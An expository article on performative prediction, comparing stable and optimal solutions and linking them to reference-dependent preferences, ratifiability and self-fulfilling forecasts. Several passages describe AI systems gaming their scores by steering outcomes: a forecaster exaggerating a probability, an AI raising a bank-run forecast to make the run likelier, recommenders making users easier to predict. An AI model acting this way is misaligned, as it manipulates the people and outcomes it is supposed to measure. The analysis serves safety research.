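# Safety objectives whose reference distribution depends on the agent's own policy

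## What is an objective that depends on the behaviour it judges?

Machine-learning systems improve by raising or lowering a score, which is nearly always an average over many cases. A forecasting system's score might be the average distance between forecast and outcome, and a recommender's might be the share of suggestions that users click. The reference distribution is the set of cases the average covers, together with how often each occurs. Textbook machine learning treats this distribution as fixed, so a system can change its score only by handling the cases better or worse.

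Often the system changes the cases as well. A bank that estimates a high risk of default charges the applicant a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. This example comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which gave the problem its standard form in machine learning. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses two kinds of hospital model to show that a prediction can make the predicted outcome either less or more likely. A warning that a patient will probably return soon after discharge prompts follow-up care, which prevents the return. A prognosis of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies.

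Predictions of this kind are called "performative", a term from the philosophy of language. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that a performative utterance does something instead of describing something, as when saying "I apologise" is itself the apology. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the worry about such predictions to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with enough authority would alter the economy and so make itself inaccurate. Economists showed in the 1950s that some forecasts can remain accurate after they are announced, but that does not settle which forecast a system will give when its score depends on the outcome.

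### The two objectives side by side

A policy gives the probability of each action an agent can take, given what the agent has observed. A predictive model is a simple policy whose only action is to issue a forecast. The parameters θ are the numbers inside the model or policy that training adjusts. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the penalty for θ on a single case z.

Suppose a model forecasts a 70% chance of rain and the loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The loss is 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. If it rains on 70% of such days, the average loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. An average like this, which weights each possible case by its probability, is called an expectation, and the list of cases with their probabilities is called a distribution.

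The ordinary objective holds one distribution D fixed:

Choose θ to minimise Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D.

The performative objective differs from it by one symbol:

Choose θ to minimise PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

D(θ) is the data distribution that results from deploying the model θ, and the distribution map is the rule that assigns a distribution to every θ. Perdomo and colleagues assume that this map has no memory, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution both times. They define the performative risk, PR(θ), as the expected loss of θ on the data that its own deployment produces.

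Since θ now appears in two places, there are two ways to lower the result. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting its users better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first route learning and the second steering.

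A solution can be defined in two ways, depending on whether it accounts for the model's effect on the distribution. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's loss on the distribution it would bring about. A model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the fixed distribution D(θ) that θ has brought about. Retraining a stable model on fresh data returns the same model.

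Performative stability and performative optimality do not imply each other. The definitions guarantee only that an optimal model's performative risk is never higher than a stable model's. Both properties apply to longer courses of action as well as to forecasts. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026), the agent's policy changes both the rewards and how one situation leads to the next, and a policy is stable if it is optimal in the environment it induces.

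### A coin that leans towards its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how the two definitions differ. Before each toss, the forecaster sees a mark X, which is either +1 or −1. The forecast probability of heads is 1/2 + θX, so θ measures how far the forecast differs from even odds. The true probability of heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's bias without the forecast's influence and ε is the fraction of θ that the forecast adds to that bias. The loss is squared error.

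With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the forecast for a toss with X = 1 is 0.5 + θ, and the true chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2θ. Tosses with X = −1 are the mirror image and give the same loss.

A forecaster who ignores the feedback studies the coin as it behaved under even-odds forecasts, finds 70% heads and sets θ = 0.2. Once the forecaster publishes the 70% forecast, the coin comes up heads 74% of the time. Refitting to the new data gives θ = 0.24, which changes the coin's bias again, and the next refit gives 0.248. The sequence converges to the only stable model, θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the forecast is 75% and 75% of tosses come up heads.

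The optimal model minimises the performative risk, which is the loss with the coin's response included. This risk is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 1/3. That model forecasts an 83% chance of heads, and the coin lands heads 77% of the time.

| Model | θ | Forecast for X = 1 | Heads that follow | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the feedback | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
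| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 1/3 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

So the forecast that is off by nearly seven percentage points gets a better score than the forecast that is exactly right. This happens because squared error has two parts: the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability, and the unavoidable error from the coin's own randomness, which shrinks as the coin becomes more lopsided. The stable model has no error from inaccuracy and 0.1875 from randomness. The optimal model's overstatement adds about 0.004 in inaccuracy, but it moves the coin far enough from even odds to reduce the error from randomness by about 0.009.

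The same sum can be split into what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. The learning part is the effect of switching to θ = 1/3 on the data that the stable model produced, which raises the loss from 0.1875 to 0.194. The steering part is the coin's shift in response to the bolder forecast, which lowers the loss by 0.011 and so accounts for all of the improvement.

A coin that leans away from its forecast produces the opposite error. With ε = −0.2, the stable model correctly forecasts 67% heads, while the optimal model forecasts 64% when the true probability is 67%. A forecast further from 50% would push the coin back towards even odds and make it harder to predict, so the better-scoring model understates the probability of heads. Optimising the score is enough to produce either error, without any preference for heads or tails, even though squared error rewards honest forecasts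 when they don't affect the outcome.

The coin's stable model is perfectly accurate because a straight-line formula can express the true probabilities exactly. A cruder model would stabilise at the best approximation it can express, which could still be wrong.

The coin is the barest case of a problem that takes at least four forms in work on AI safety:

- **Public forecasts.** In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers consult it before deciding whether to withdraw their money.
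- **Advice on actions.** An adviser who predicts what each available action would lead to, and whose score is accuracy, has a reason to push the decision-maker towards actions with predictable results, as Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, argues.
- **Penalties with a baseline.** Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract from an agent's reward a measure of how far the world has departed from a reference state, and some natural choices of that state depend on what the agent did earlier.
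- **Goals learned from people.** Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe a child who will adopt whatever career a parent names and who, knowing that one parent will say banker and the other doctor, settles the matter by choosing which to ask.

### Drift from outside and shift from within

Reference distributions also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. Krueger and colleagues contrast two road-safety systems. The inputs to a crash predictor trained on summer data change when it snows in winter, but the predictor doesn't cause the snow. An effective collision alarm makes drivers brake, so there are fewer collisions to predict. Fybish and Susnjak draw the same distinction for hospitals. An ageing population changes the mix of patients regardless of the hospital's software, whereas a triage model changes which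 patients turn up.

Both kinds of change make old data misleading, and the usual remedy is to retrain. Snow falls regardless of which model the agent chooses, so the agent can't improve its score by changing the weather. But when the distribution depends on θ, each candidate model faces its own distribution, and the agent can improve its score by choosing a model whose distribution is easier.

Most real settings contain some of each, and Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the mixture as one formula. At time t the data come from

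D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t,

where P_t is a distribution that the model cannot affect and α_t, between 0 and 1, is its share. Applied to the coin, this shows how the temptation scales. Let half of all tosses come from a coin that ignores the forecast and keeps its natural 70%. The stable θ falls from 0.25 to 0.22 and the optimal one from 0.33 to 0.25, so the distance between them shrinks by about two thirds. If all the tosses come from the indifferent coin, both equal 0.2 and the two definitions coincide. Nor does it help the forecaster if the indifferent coin changes its lean from month to month. That makes the right answer harder to track, but it adds nothing to steer.

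Distinguishing drift caused by a model's predictions from outside drift is harder than defining the two, because the recorded data look much the same either way. Perdomo and colleagues interpret D(θ) causally, as the distribution that would result from intervening to set the model to θ, and testing a causal claim like that usually requires an experiment. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) designed one in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*. Their detector replaces the trained model for some or all incoming cases. It divides an input's range into bands, assigns each band a prediction in a fixed checkerboard pattern, and swaps the predictions after a set number of cases. If the predictions are causing the change, cases should become denser or sparser in step with the swaps, while outside drift would not be expected to follow that timing.

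On synthetic streams of 100,000 cases, the method detected feedback reliably when the feedback was strong or the periods between swaps were long. It missed weak feedback when the periods were short, and on streams with no feedback it raised a false alarm in from none to a fifth of the runs. It also worked less well as the trained model handled more cases. However it is tuned, the test requires somebody to act on predictions selected according to a pattern. A video site could probably accept this for a week, but a hospital ward could not accept it for prognoses of death.

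### What counts as manipulation

In everyday use, manipulation is a moral term for something people do to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that writers usually distinguish it from both coercion and rational persuasion. It sorts most accounts into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. For AI systems, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds that definitions depend on whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it acts with intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether the influence does harm.

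The study of performative objectives needs a narrower definition of manipulation. Here, an agent manipulates when it chooses an output because of how that output affects the standard or outcome that determines its score. This definition requires an incentive and a weak form of intent, but not covertness or harm. The optimal coin forecaster manipulates in this sense, though it deceives no one about its method and harms no one.

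The word "because" is essential to that definition. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, first counts every departure from the original probability as manipulation, but then points out that if any forecast would move the probability, the forecaster cannot avoid manipulating it. In the coin example, every forecast except even odds moves the probability, and even the stable model moves it from 70% to 75%. The two forecasters differ in how they would respond if the coin were fixed at its current probability. The stable forecaster would still say 75%, whereas the optimal forecaster would drop from 83% to 77%, because it had added the extra points only for their effect on the coin. Carroll and colleagues discuss a similar test for intent, based on whether a system would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

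The definition also covers ordinary tasks. An agent tidying a room picks its actions for their effect on the outcome that earns its reward, which is acceptable because the designers wanted the room changed. Problems can arise when the designers meant the outcome to serve as a measure, as with a forecast, a baseline or a person's stated wishes. Even then, the effect isn't always harmful, since the collision alarm shows that a system can change its own data to everyone's benefit.

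An agent can make an accurate forecast and still have chosen it for its effect. In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would each be accurate once readers had seen them. If near-certain events earn better scores, an AI could announce 90% instead of 60% to make a run more likely, and its forecast would still be accurate.

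## Should the reference be held fixed or allowed to move with the choice?

Stable solutions hold the reference distribution fixed, while optimal solutions let it move with the policy. Economists and philosophers had already studied this difference as a general question about rational choice. Economists encountered it when studying people who compare what they get with what they expected, and philosophers encountered it when studying decisions where choosing an act is evidence about the chooser's situation.

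### Expectations that a plan creates

A worker who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 will probably feel the shortfall as a loss, even if the job makes them richer than before. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) build a theory of choice on this observation in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, a person's utility (the quantity they try to maximise) combines the ordinary value of the outcome with a feeling of gain or loss from comparing the outcome with what they recently expected. Losses weigh more than gains of the same size. Kőszegi and Rabin also assume that people predict their own behaviour correctly, so a plan to buy shoes creates an expectation of owning them, which makes it more painful to leave the shop without them.

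Suppose that each dollar of gain adds 1 to utility and each dollar of loss subtracts 3, on top of the outcome's ordinary value. A person who was unsure what to expect compares the outcome with each possibility they had considered, weighted by its probability. Someone who expected either nothing or $100 at even odds and receives $50 gets 50 from the money, 25 from the half-weighted gain over $0, and −75 from the half-weighted loss relative to $100, for a total of zero.

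Write U(F | G) for the expected utility of outcomes with distribution F to a person who expected distribution G. A plan F is a personal equilibrium if, for every available alternative F′,

U(F | F) ≥ U(F′ | F).

Someone who expects to follow such a plan will want to carry it out when the time comes. There can be several, and the preferred personal equilibrium is the one with the highest U(F | F). Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007), add a solution for people who commit themselves so early that their expectations adjust to the decision before the outcome arrives. They call F a choice-acclimating personal equilibrium if, for every alternative,

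U(F | F) ≥ U(F′ | F′).

The two definitions differ only in their last symbol. In a personal equilibrium, the person judges both F and F′ against the expectation of F, whereas in a choice-acclimating one they judge each plan against the expectation of that plan.

A shopper deciding whether to buy shoes at a known price can satisfy the first condition with either plan over a wide range of prices. Let the shoes be worth v to the shopper and cost p. A shopper who expects to buy gets v − p from buying, with no feeling of gain or loss. Walking out would mean a gain of p in money and a loss of 3v in shoes, or p − 3v in all, so the shopper buys at any price up to 2v. A shopper who expects to walk out gets 0 from doing so. Buying would give this shopper v − p, plus a gain of v in shoes and a loss of 3p in money, or 2v − 4p in all, so the shopper walks out at any price above v/2. Both plans are therefore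 personal equilibria at every price between v/2 and 2v. If the shoes are worth $100 and cost $150, a shopper who expects to buy them will do so and end up $50 worse off than one who expects to walk out and does.

The preferred equilibrium and the choice-acclimating equilibrium both give the sensible answer, which is to buy if the price is below v. When nothing is uncertain, a person who carries out a plan feels neither gain nor loss, so letting the reference move with the plan doesn't change how the plans rank.

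### A free ticket that nobody wants

Uncertainty changes this. If we offer the same person a free ticket with a 25% chance of winning $100, its value depends on both what they do and what they expected to do.

| | Expected to refuse | Expected to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 50 | −12.5 |
| Refuses | 0 | −75 |

If the person expected to refuse, accepting brings $25 on average, plus a feeling of gain worth another 25, because any prize is a pleasant surprise. If the person expected to accept, refusing means giving up a 25% chance of $100, which feels like a loss of 0.25 × 300 = 75.

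The remaining entry, −12.5, comes from comparing the ticket with itself. The probability that the person wins after imagining a loss is 0.25 × 0.75, and the probability that they lose after imagining a win is the same. The gains contribute 18.75 and the losses −56.25, so the feelings total −37.5. Adding the average prize of 25 gives −12.5.

With the expectation fixed, the person compares entries within a column. Accepting is better in both columns, so it is the only personal equilibrium. With a moving expectation, the person compares the diagonal entries, refusing as expected (0) and accepting as expected (−12.5), and turns down free money. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that this cannot happen with a fixed reference, where a person never chooses an option that another option beats outright.

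Their general formula for a ticket with prize g and winning chance p, on top of existing wealth, is

pg[1 − (1 − p)η(λ − 1)],

where η is the weight on gains and ηλ the weight on losses. With weights of 1 and 3, the person refuses every such ticket with a winning chance below one half. The same weights give a simple rule for any gamble chosen well in advance: it is worth its average payoff minus the average gap between two independent draws from it. Narrowing the spread of outcomes raises utility even if it does nothing for the average, and a large enough reduction can pay for a lower average. A moving reference can thus reward predictability for its own sake. Kőszegi and Rabin prove an extreme version, in which a person who puts enough weight on gains and losses always takes the best sure amount, whatever gambles are on offer.

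Kőszegi and Rabin argue that the result has some basis in psychology. They cite Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein's suggestion that a small chance of release could make a prisoner worse off by making it harder to bear staying in prison, as well as experiments in which people valued a risky option below its worst possible outcome. But they add that people may not foresee how hope will make a later disappointment worse, in which case people would take the ticket.

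### When the reference is already in the past

Kőszegi and Rabin choose between the two conditions based on timing, since the underlying preferences are the same in both. Someone deciding at the rental counter whether to insure a car can no longer change the expectations they arrived with. But someone who buys a policy a year ahead will be used to having it by the time anything goes wrong. Kőszegi and Rabin consider it a weakness that their theory doesn't specify how long this adjustment takes.

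A fixed reference can leave people worse off. Suppose the shoes are worth $100 and the price is equally likely to be $0 or $50. The only personal equilibrium is to buy at both prices, because the shopper will certainly take free shoes and the resulting attachment makes $50 worth paying. But paying $50 feels like a loss compared with the chance of paying nothing. If the loss weight is above 7, with the gain weight still at 1, the shopper would be better off if the shop were closed. Planning never to buy would avoid this loss, but the shopper wouldn't stick to the plan.

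The same problem arises over time. *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2009) describes a consumer who divides money between two periods, where the best plan may be to spend half in each. But once the first period arrives, spending a little more than planned is a pleasant surprise, and it may outweigh the bad news that less is left for the second. A consumer who has no way to commit to the best plan then abandons it.

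These conditions have the same form as the two solutions for performative models, though the comparison is my own. Personal equilibrium corresponds to performative stability, and choice-acclimating equilibrium corresponds to performative optimality. The optimal coin forecaster also has the consumer's commitment problem, because refitting it to the data it produced would change its forecast.

The two theories match only partly, because they hold different things fixed. A data scientist who tests a new model on data the old one produced keeps the outcomes fixed and changes only the forecasts, whereas a shopper who considers departing from a plan changes the outcomes and keeps only the expectation fixed. Kőszegi and Rabin's reference is a standard of comparison, so it is more like the baseline of a penalty than a forecaster's data.

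Finding the preferred equilibrium also takes more than checking that a plan is stable. Consider a person who faces a 50% chance of losing $100 and can insure against it for $55. Taking the risk is a personal equilibrium worth −100, and insuring is another, worth −55. The person prefers to insure, even though the premium exceeds the average loss of $50. Each plan passes the equilibrium test with its own expectation held fixed, but choosing the better one means comparing them under different expectations. That comparison lets the reference move with the choice again, so it rewards predictability. An AI makes the same kind of comparison when it uses scores to choose among several accurate forecasts of a bank run.

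### Acts that survive being chosen

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey values an act by the utility one should expect given that one performs it. This rule counts everything the act indicates, including things it does not cause. Jeffrey restates the rule in Chapter 4 of a later text on decision and illustrates the problem with a hypothesis that the statistician R. A. Fisher raised in the 1950s, that a gene inclines people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. If that were so, quitting would be evidence that one lacks the gene but would not improve one's health, and Jeffrey's rule could still recommend it.

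The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A person may take a closed box alone or take it together with a visible $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Jeffrey's rule favours taking one box, because doing so is strong evidence that the box contains $1,000,000. But the contents are already fixed, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 whether the closed box is full or empty. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes, therefore recommends taking both.

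Jeffrey's response, in the second edition of 1983, was to require that an act be ratifiable, meaning that it is still the best act on the supposition that one has finally chosen it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes this precise. Let U(B | A) be the expected utility of act B, computed with the beliefs about the world that one would have on learning that one will do A. Then A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

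U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A).

Taking both boxes passes, but taking one fails, because a person who knows they will take one should believe the million is there, and would then get more by taking both. Skyrms also shows that Jeffrey's original rule maximises U(A | A), so it compares U(A | A) with U(B | B).

The inequalities are those of personal and choice-acclimating equilibrium. Joyce, in *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, an encyclopedia entry, remarks that ratifiability reappeared in economics as Kőszegi and Rabin's personal equilibrium. The free ticket has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with the person's own earlier expectation in place of the predictor. Accepting is better whatever the person expected, yet people who expect to refuse, and do, fare better than people who expect to accept, and do. (This last parallel is the present author's.)

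Skyrms uses two demons to show what can go wrong. A nice demon predicts which of two acts a person will choose and arranges a reward for it, worth 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. Both acts are ratifiable. A mean demon arranges a penalty of 50 or 100 for whichever act it foresees, and nothing for the other. Neither act is ratifiable, since deciding on one is a reason to switch. Letting the person choose at random can restore a ratifiable option, but only if randomising lowers the payoff by little or nothing and the demon cannot predict the result.

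Schwarz, another philosopher, describes two rules that people might use to choose among several ratifiable acts. The first rule selects the ratifiable act with the highest expected utility on present beliefs. The second selects the one with the highest expected utility on the supposition that one chooses it, which has the same form as preferred personal equilibrium. The rules disagree in Skyrms's version of the nice demon case, where the person starts out 90% sure of choosing the first act. On those beliefs the first act is worth 0.9 and the second 0.2, so the first rule selects the first act. The second rule selects the second act, which is worth 2 if chosen, while the first is worth 1 if chosen. Schwarz objects that such rules often give no answer in the cases that prompted them.

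### Predicting a choice and responding to it

Whether ratifiability supports stable forecasts over optimal ones depends on how the forecast and the outcome are connected. Skyrms's test assumes that the person's acts do not causally influence the relevant states of the world. The following application to the coin is my own.

Suppose first that a predictor foresees the forecast and weights the coin accordingly before the forecaster speaks. The coin is already fixed, so a forecast is ratifiable exactly when it is stable, which here means 75%. Jeffrey's original rule selects the optimal forecast, 83%, because it evaluates each forecast using the coin weighting that would go with it.

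Now suppose that the coin responds to the forecast after the announcement, as depositors respond to news about their bank. The states outside the forecaster's influence now include only the coin's tendency to respond, and no longer its final bias. Causal decision theory counts the response as an effect of the forecast, so 83% is now the ratifiable choice as well as the one with the highest value on Jeffrey's rule. The stable forecast of 75% is not ratifiable, because a forecaster who had settled on it could do better by announcing 83%.

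Performative prediction mostly concerns the second kind of case. Stability there requires ignoring a real effect of one's act, whereas ratifiability requires ignoring only an apparent one. A forecaster refitting to last month's data can have a good reason to ignore the effect, because its choice can't change those data, but that reason doesn't apply to next month's data, which its choice can affect.

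Ratifiability has lost some support as a rule for choosing even in decision theory, where it originated. According to Joyce, critics persuaded Jeffrey to give it up as a solution to Newcomb's problem, because knowing one's choice need not remove a misleading link between the act and the state of the world. Jeffrey later argued that such problems are not genuine decisions. Rabinowicz had held that an act's stability gives an agent at least some reason to prefer it, but he later withdrew that claim too. Skyrms, however, proves a limited result in favor of ratifiability. If the act a person settles on remains ratifiable up to the moment of decision, and the person's beliefs about the world given each act change continuously, then that act has the highest expected utility at that moment.

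### Beliefs that change what they are about

In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves applied these questions to belief. Epistemic decision theory treats a person's degrees of belief as if the person chose them, with accuracy as the only aim. Greaves dropped the assumption, made in earlier work, that the choice does not affect the facts.

In one of Greaves's cases, an insecure boss is less likely to promote an employee who seems confident, and the chance of promotion is 1 − x if the employee's confidence in being promoted is x. The only stable confidence level, where confidence equals the resulting chance, is x = 1/2, and this also has the lowest expected squared error. In another case, a man about to leap across a chasm has a chance of success equal to his confidence. Every confidence level is therefore stable, but expected squared error is lowest when he is certain of success or certain of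 failure.

The hardest case involves Emily, who can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she believes to degree x that the first child is there, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2. If she fully believes what she sees, each of the ten comes out with probability 1/2, and her expected squared error, summed over all eleven children, is at best 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she instead becomes certain that the first child is not there, her total error falls to 1, because she is wrong about that child but can predict perfectly that the other ten will come out.

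Almost nobody thinks it rational for Emily to deny what she sees. Greaves found that a variant of causal decision theory gives good answers in most of the cases, but none of the theories she considered matches the intuitive verdict in cases like Emily's. Emily's beliefs affect the children, so a causal theory has to count that effect.

In the terms of performative prediction (again my comparison), the optimal solution is for Emily to deny that the first child exists, and the stable one is to believe that it does. If the ten other children's chances stay fixed at one half, she does best to believe in the first child and assign one half to each of the ten. If their chances stay fixed at certainty, she can remove her remaining error by admitting that the first child exists, so the denial is not stable. Choosing the stable solution gives the answer that most people find rational, but it doesn't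 help the man at the chasm, because every degree of confidence is stable for him.

Emily also goes further than the optimal coin forecaster, who only exaggerates a probability. She gives up a fact she already knows so that the other questions become easier. Aiming for accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the total score treats an error avoided by changing the world the same as one avoided by knowing it better. To rule it out, we need a further judgement about what the score is for. A person who refuses the free ticket avoids a disappointment they would really have felt, so for them the moving reference should count. But someone who asks Emily whether there is a child on the grass gains nothing from the other ten being easier to predict.

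## When does a forecast stay correct after it is announced?

A forecaster can choose a stable forecast only if one exists, and social scientists long disagreed about whether one always does. Morgenstern argued in 1928 that authoritative economic forecasts defeat themselves, and he compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty by train. If Holmes heads for Dover, Moriarty will go there to catch him, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out too, which makes Dover the better choice again, and so on without end.

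*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes forecasts that make themselves true. In its parable, a sound bank fails in 1932 because depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent, believe it, and rush to withdraw their money. The rumour was false when it started, but the withdrawals made it true, so anyone who later checks it against events will find that it was borne out. Merton called this a "reign of error" and used it to explain how prejudice survives. White trade unionists excluded Black workers because they saw them as strikebreakers, which left many of those workers with little choice but to take strikebreaking jobs.

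Merton thought that only human affairs worked this way, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. The philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". Like Merton, he believed for a time that this effect separated the social sciences from the natural ones, but he later pointed out that expectations also play a part in biology.

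### A curve that has to cross a line

*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) quotes a standard example from the philosopher Roger Buck. An economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. The growers believe the forecast and plant something else, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise.

Suppose the price would be $4 if the economist announced nothing, and that announcing a price p leads to an actual price of f(p) = 9 − p/2, because growers plant less when they expect a lower price. Announcing $4 leads to a price of $7, and announcing $7 leads to $5.50. But announcing $6 leads to $6, so the economist can publish a correct forecast by accounting for the growers' response.

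*The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), proved that such a forecast exists under broad conditions. Herbert Simon also proved this in a 1954 paper, which applied the idea to election polls that affect how people vote. The proof requires that the quantity have a lowest possible value k and a highest possible value K, and that the reaction function f be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

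For a single quantity, the argument can be shown on a graph with the announced value p on the horizontal axis, the resulting value f(p) on the vertical axis, and a 45° line where the two are equal. At the left edge, the forecast is k and the outcome cannot be lower than k, so the curve starts on or above the line. At the right edge, the forecast is K and the outcome cannot be higher than K, so the curve ends on or below the line. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the line somewhere, and there f(p) = p, so the announced forecast is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of many quantities.

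Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the hard part of social forecasting is making a correct private forecast, since a correct public one will normally exist too. The proof is sound, so critics have attacked its assumptions. Harel reports that one critic suggested the theorem may not be true of anything in the real world, and argues that people's reactions often violate the continuity assumption. Jordan found in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

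Another objection is that although the fixed point exists, probably no one could find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. If only half the growers believe it, the correct price to announce is different.

The economist could look for the correct forecast by announcing each year the price that followed the last forecast. With the reaction above, the announcements run $4, $7, $5.50, $6.25, $5.88, and approach $6. But suppose the growers react three times as strongly, so that f(p) = 15 − 1.5p. The correct forecast is still $6, but an economist who starts at $5 then announces $7.50, $3.75 and $9.38, with each miss 50% larger than the one before.

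The curve can also cross the line more than once. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an AI how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that investors will read the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be correct once announced, but the 80% forecast is unstable. If the curve crosses the line from above at 10% and at 90%, it must cross from below in between, where it is steeper than the line. A forecast slightly above 80% then makes the actual probability of success higher still, and repeatedly correcting the forecast moves it to 90%.

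### Retraining as a search for a fixed point

A lender that fits a model to last year's loans, deploys it and refits it to this year's loans is doing what the wheat economist did. Starting from a model θ₀, each round of retraining picks

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under three conditions, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

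Two of them concern the loss, which forms a surface above the space of possible models, with the best model at the lowest point. The loss is γ-strongly convex if this surface curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least γ, so that the slope at a distance r from the lowest point is at least γr. It is β-smooth if the slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data, and by at most β for each unit of change in the model.

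The remaining condition limits how strongly the data distribution responds to changes in the model. The distribution map has sensitivity ε if changing the model by one unit never moves the data distribution by more than ε. Perdomo and colleagues measure that movement with the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of earth, this is the average distance one would have to carry the earth to turn one pile into the other. The theorem requires ε to be less than γ/β.

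The proof compares two models, θ and θ′, before and after retraining. They start a distance d apart, and retraining turns them into G(θ) and G(θ′).

1. The data that θ and θ′ bring about differ by at most εd.
2. G(θ′) is the bottom of the bowl for the data from θ′, so the slope there is zero. Switching to the data from θ changes that slope to at most βεd.
3. A point with so gentle a slope must be near the bottom of the new bowl, G(θ). Since the slope at distance r is at least γr, the distance is at most βεd/γ.

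In symbols,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining always brings two models closer together. There cannot be two stable models, because retraining would have to leave both in place and also bring them closer. And since each step of retraining is shorter than the last by at least the factor εβ/γ, the sequence settles on a limit, which is the stable model. (The full proof also covers the case where the best model lies at the edge of the permitted range.)

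For the coin that leans towards its forecast, γ and β both equal 2, so the factor is ε = 0.2. If the first forecast is even odds, the successive distances to the stable model are 0.25, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002, each one fifth of the one before. The coin therefore converges at exactly the slowest rate the theorem allows.

The theorem assumes that each round supplies enough data to reveal D(θ) exactly. Perdomo and colleagues also prove a version for finite samples, in which retraining very probably ends up close to the stable model if ε is below γ/(2β). But the number of samples their proof requires grows exponentially with the number of features recorded about each case, so the result offers little practical assurance to a lender that records dozens of features.

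### What goes wrong without each condition

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Strong convexity matters even when the outcome barely responds to the model. Let the loss be yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome y be εθ, where ε is a positive constant. For any fixed nonzero y, this loss is linear in θ, so the best model is at −1 or 1. If θ starts above zero, y is positive and retraining moves θ to −1. That makes y negative, so retraining moves θ to 1, and it alternates between the two forever. The only stable model is θ = 0, and retraining never reaches it from any other starting point, however small ε is. In ordinary machine learning, a loss like this causes much less trouble because changing the model doesn't change the data.

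A loss with a kink fails for a similar reason. The slope changes abruptly at the kink, so a small change in the data can change the best model a lot. In the paper's example, repeated retraining also alternates between two values, even though the loss is strongly convex.

Squared error with an outcome of 1 + εθ, where θ is the forecast, shows what happens when only the sensitivity ε is too high. Here γ equals β, so the theorem covers any ε below 1. At ε = 1, the outcome is always one more than the forecast, so no forecast can be correct. At ε = 2, a forecast of −1 would be correct, but a forecaster who starts at 0 and keeps updating to the latest outcome moves to 1, 3, 7 and 15.

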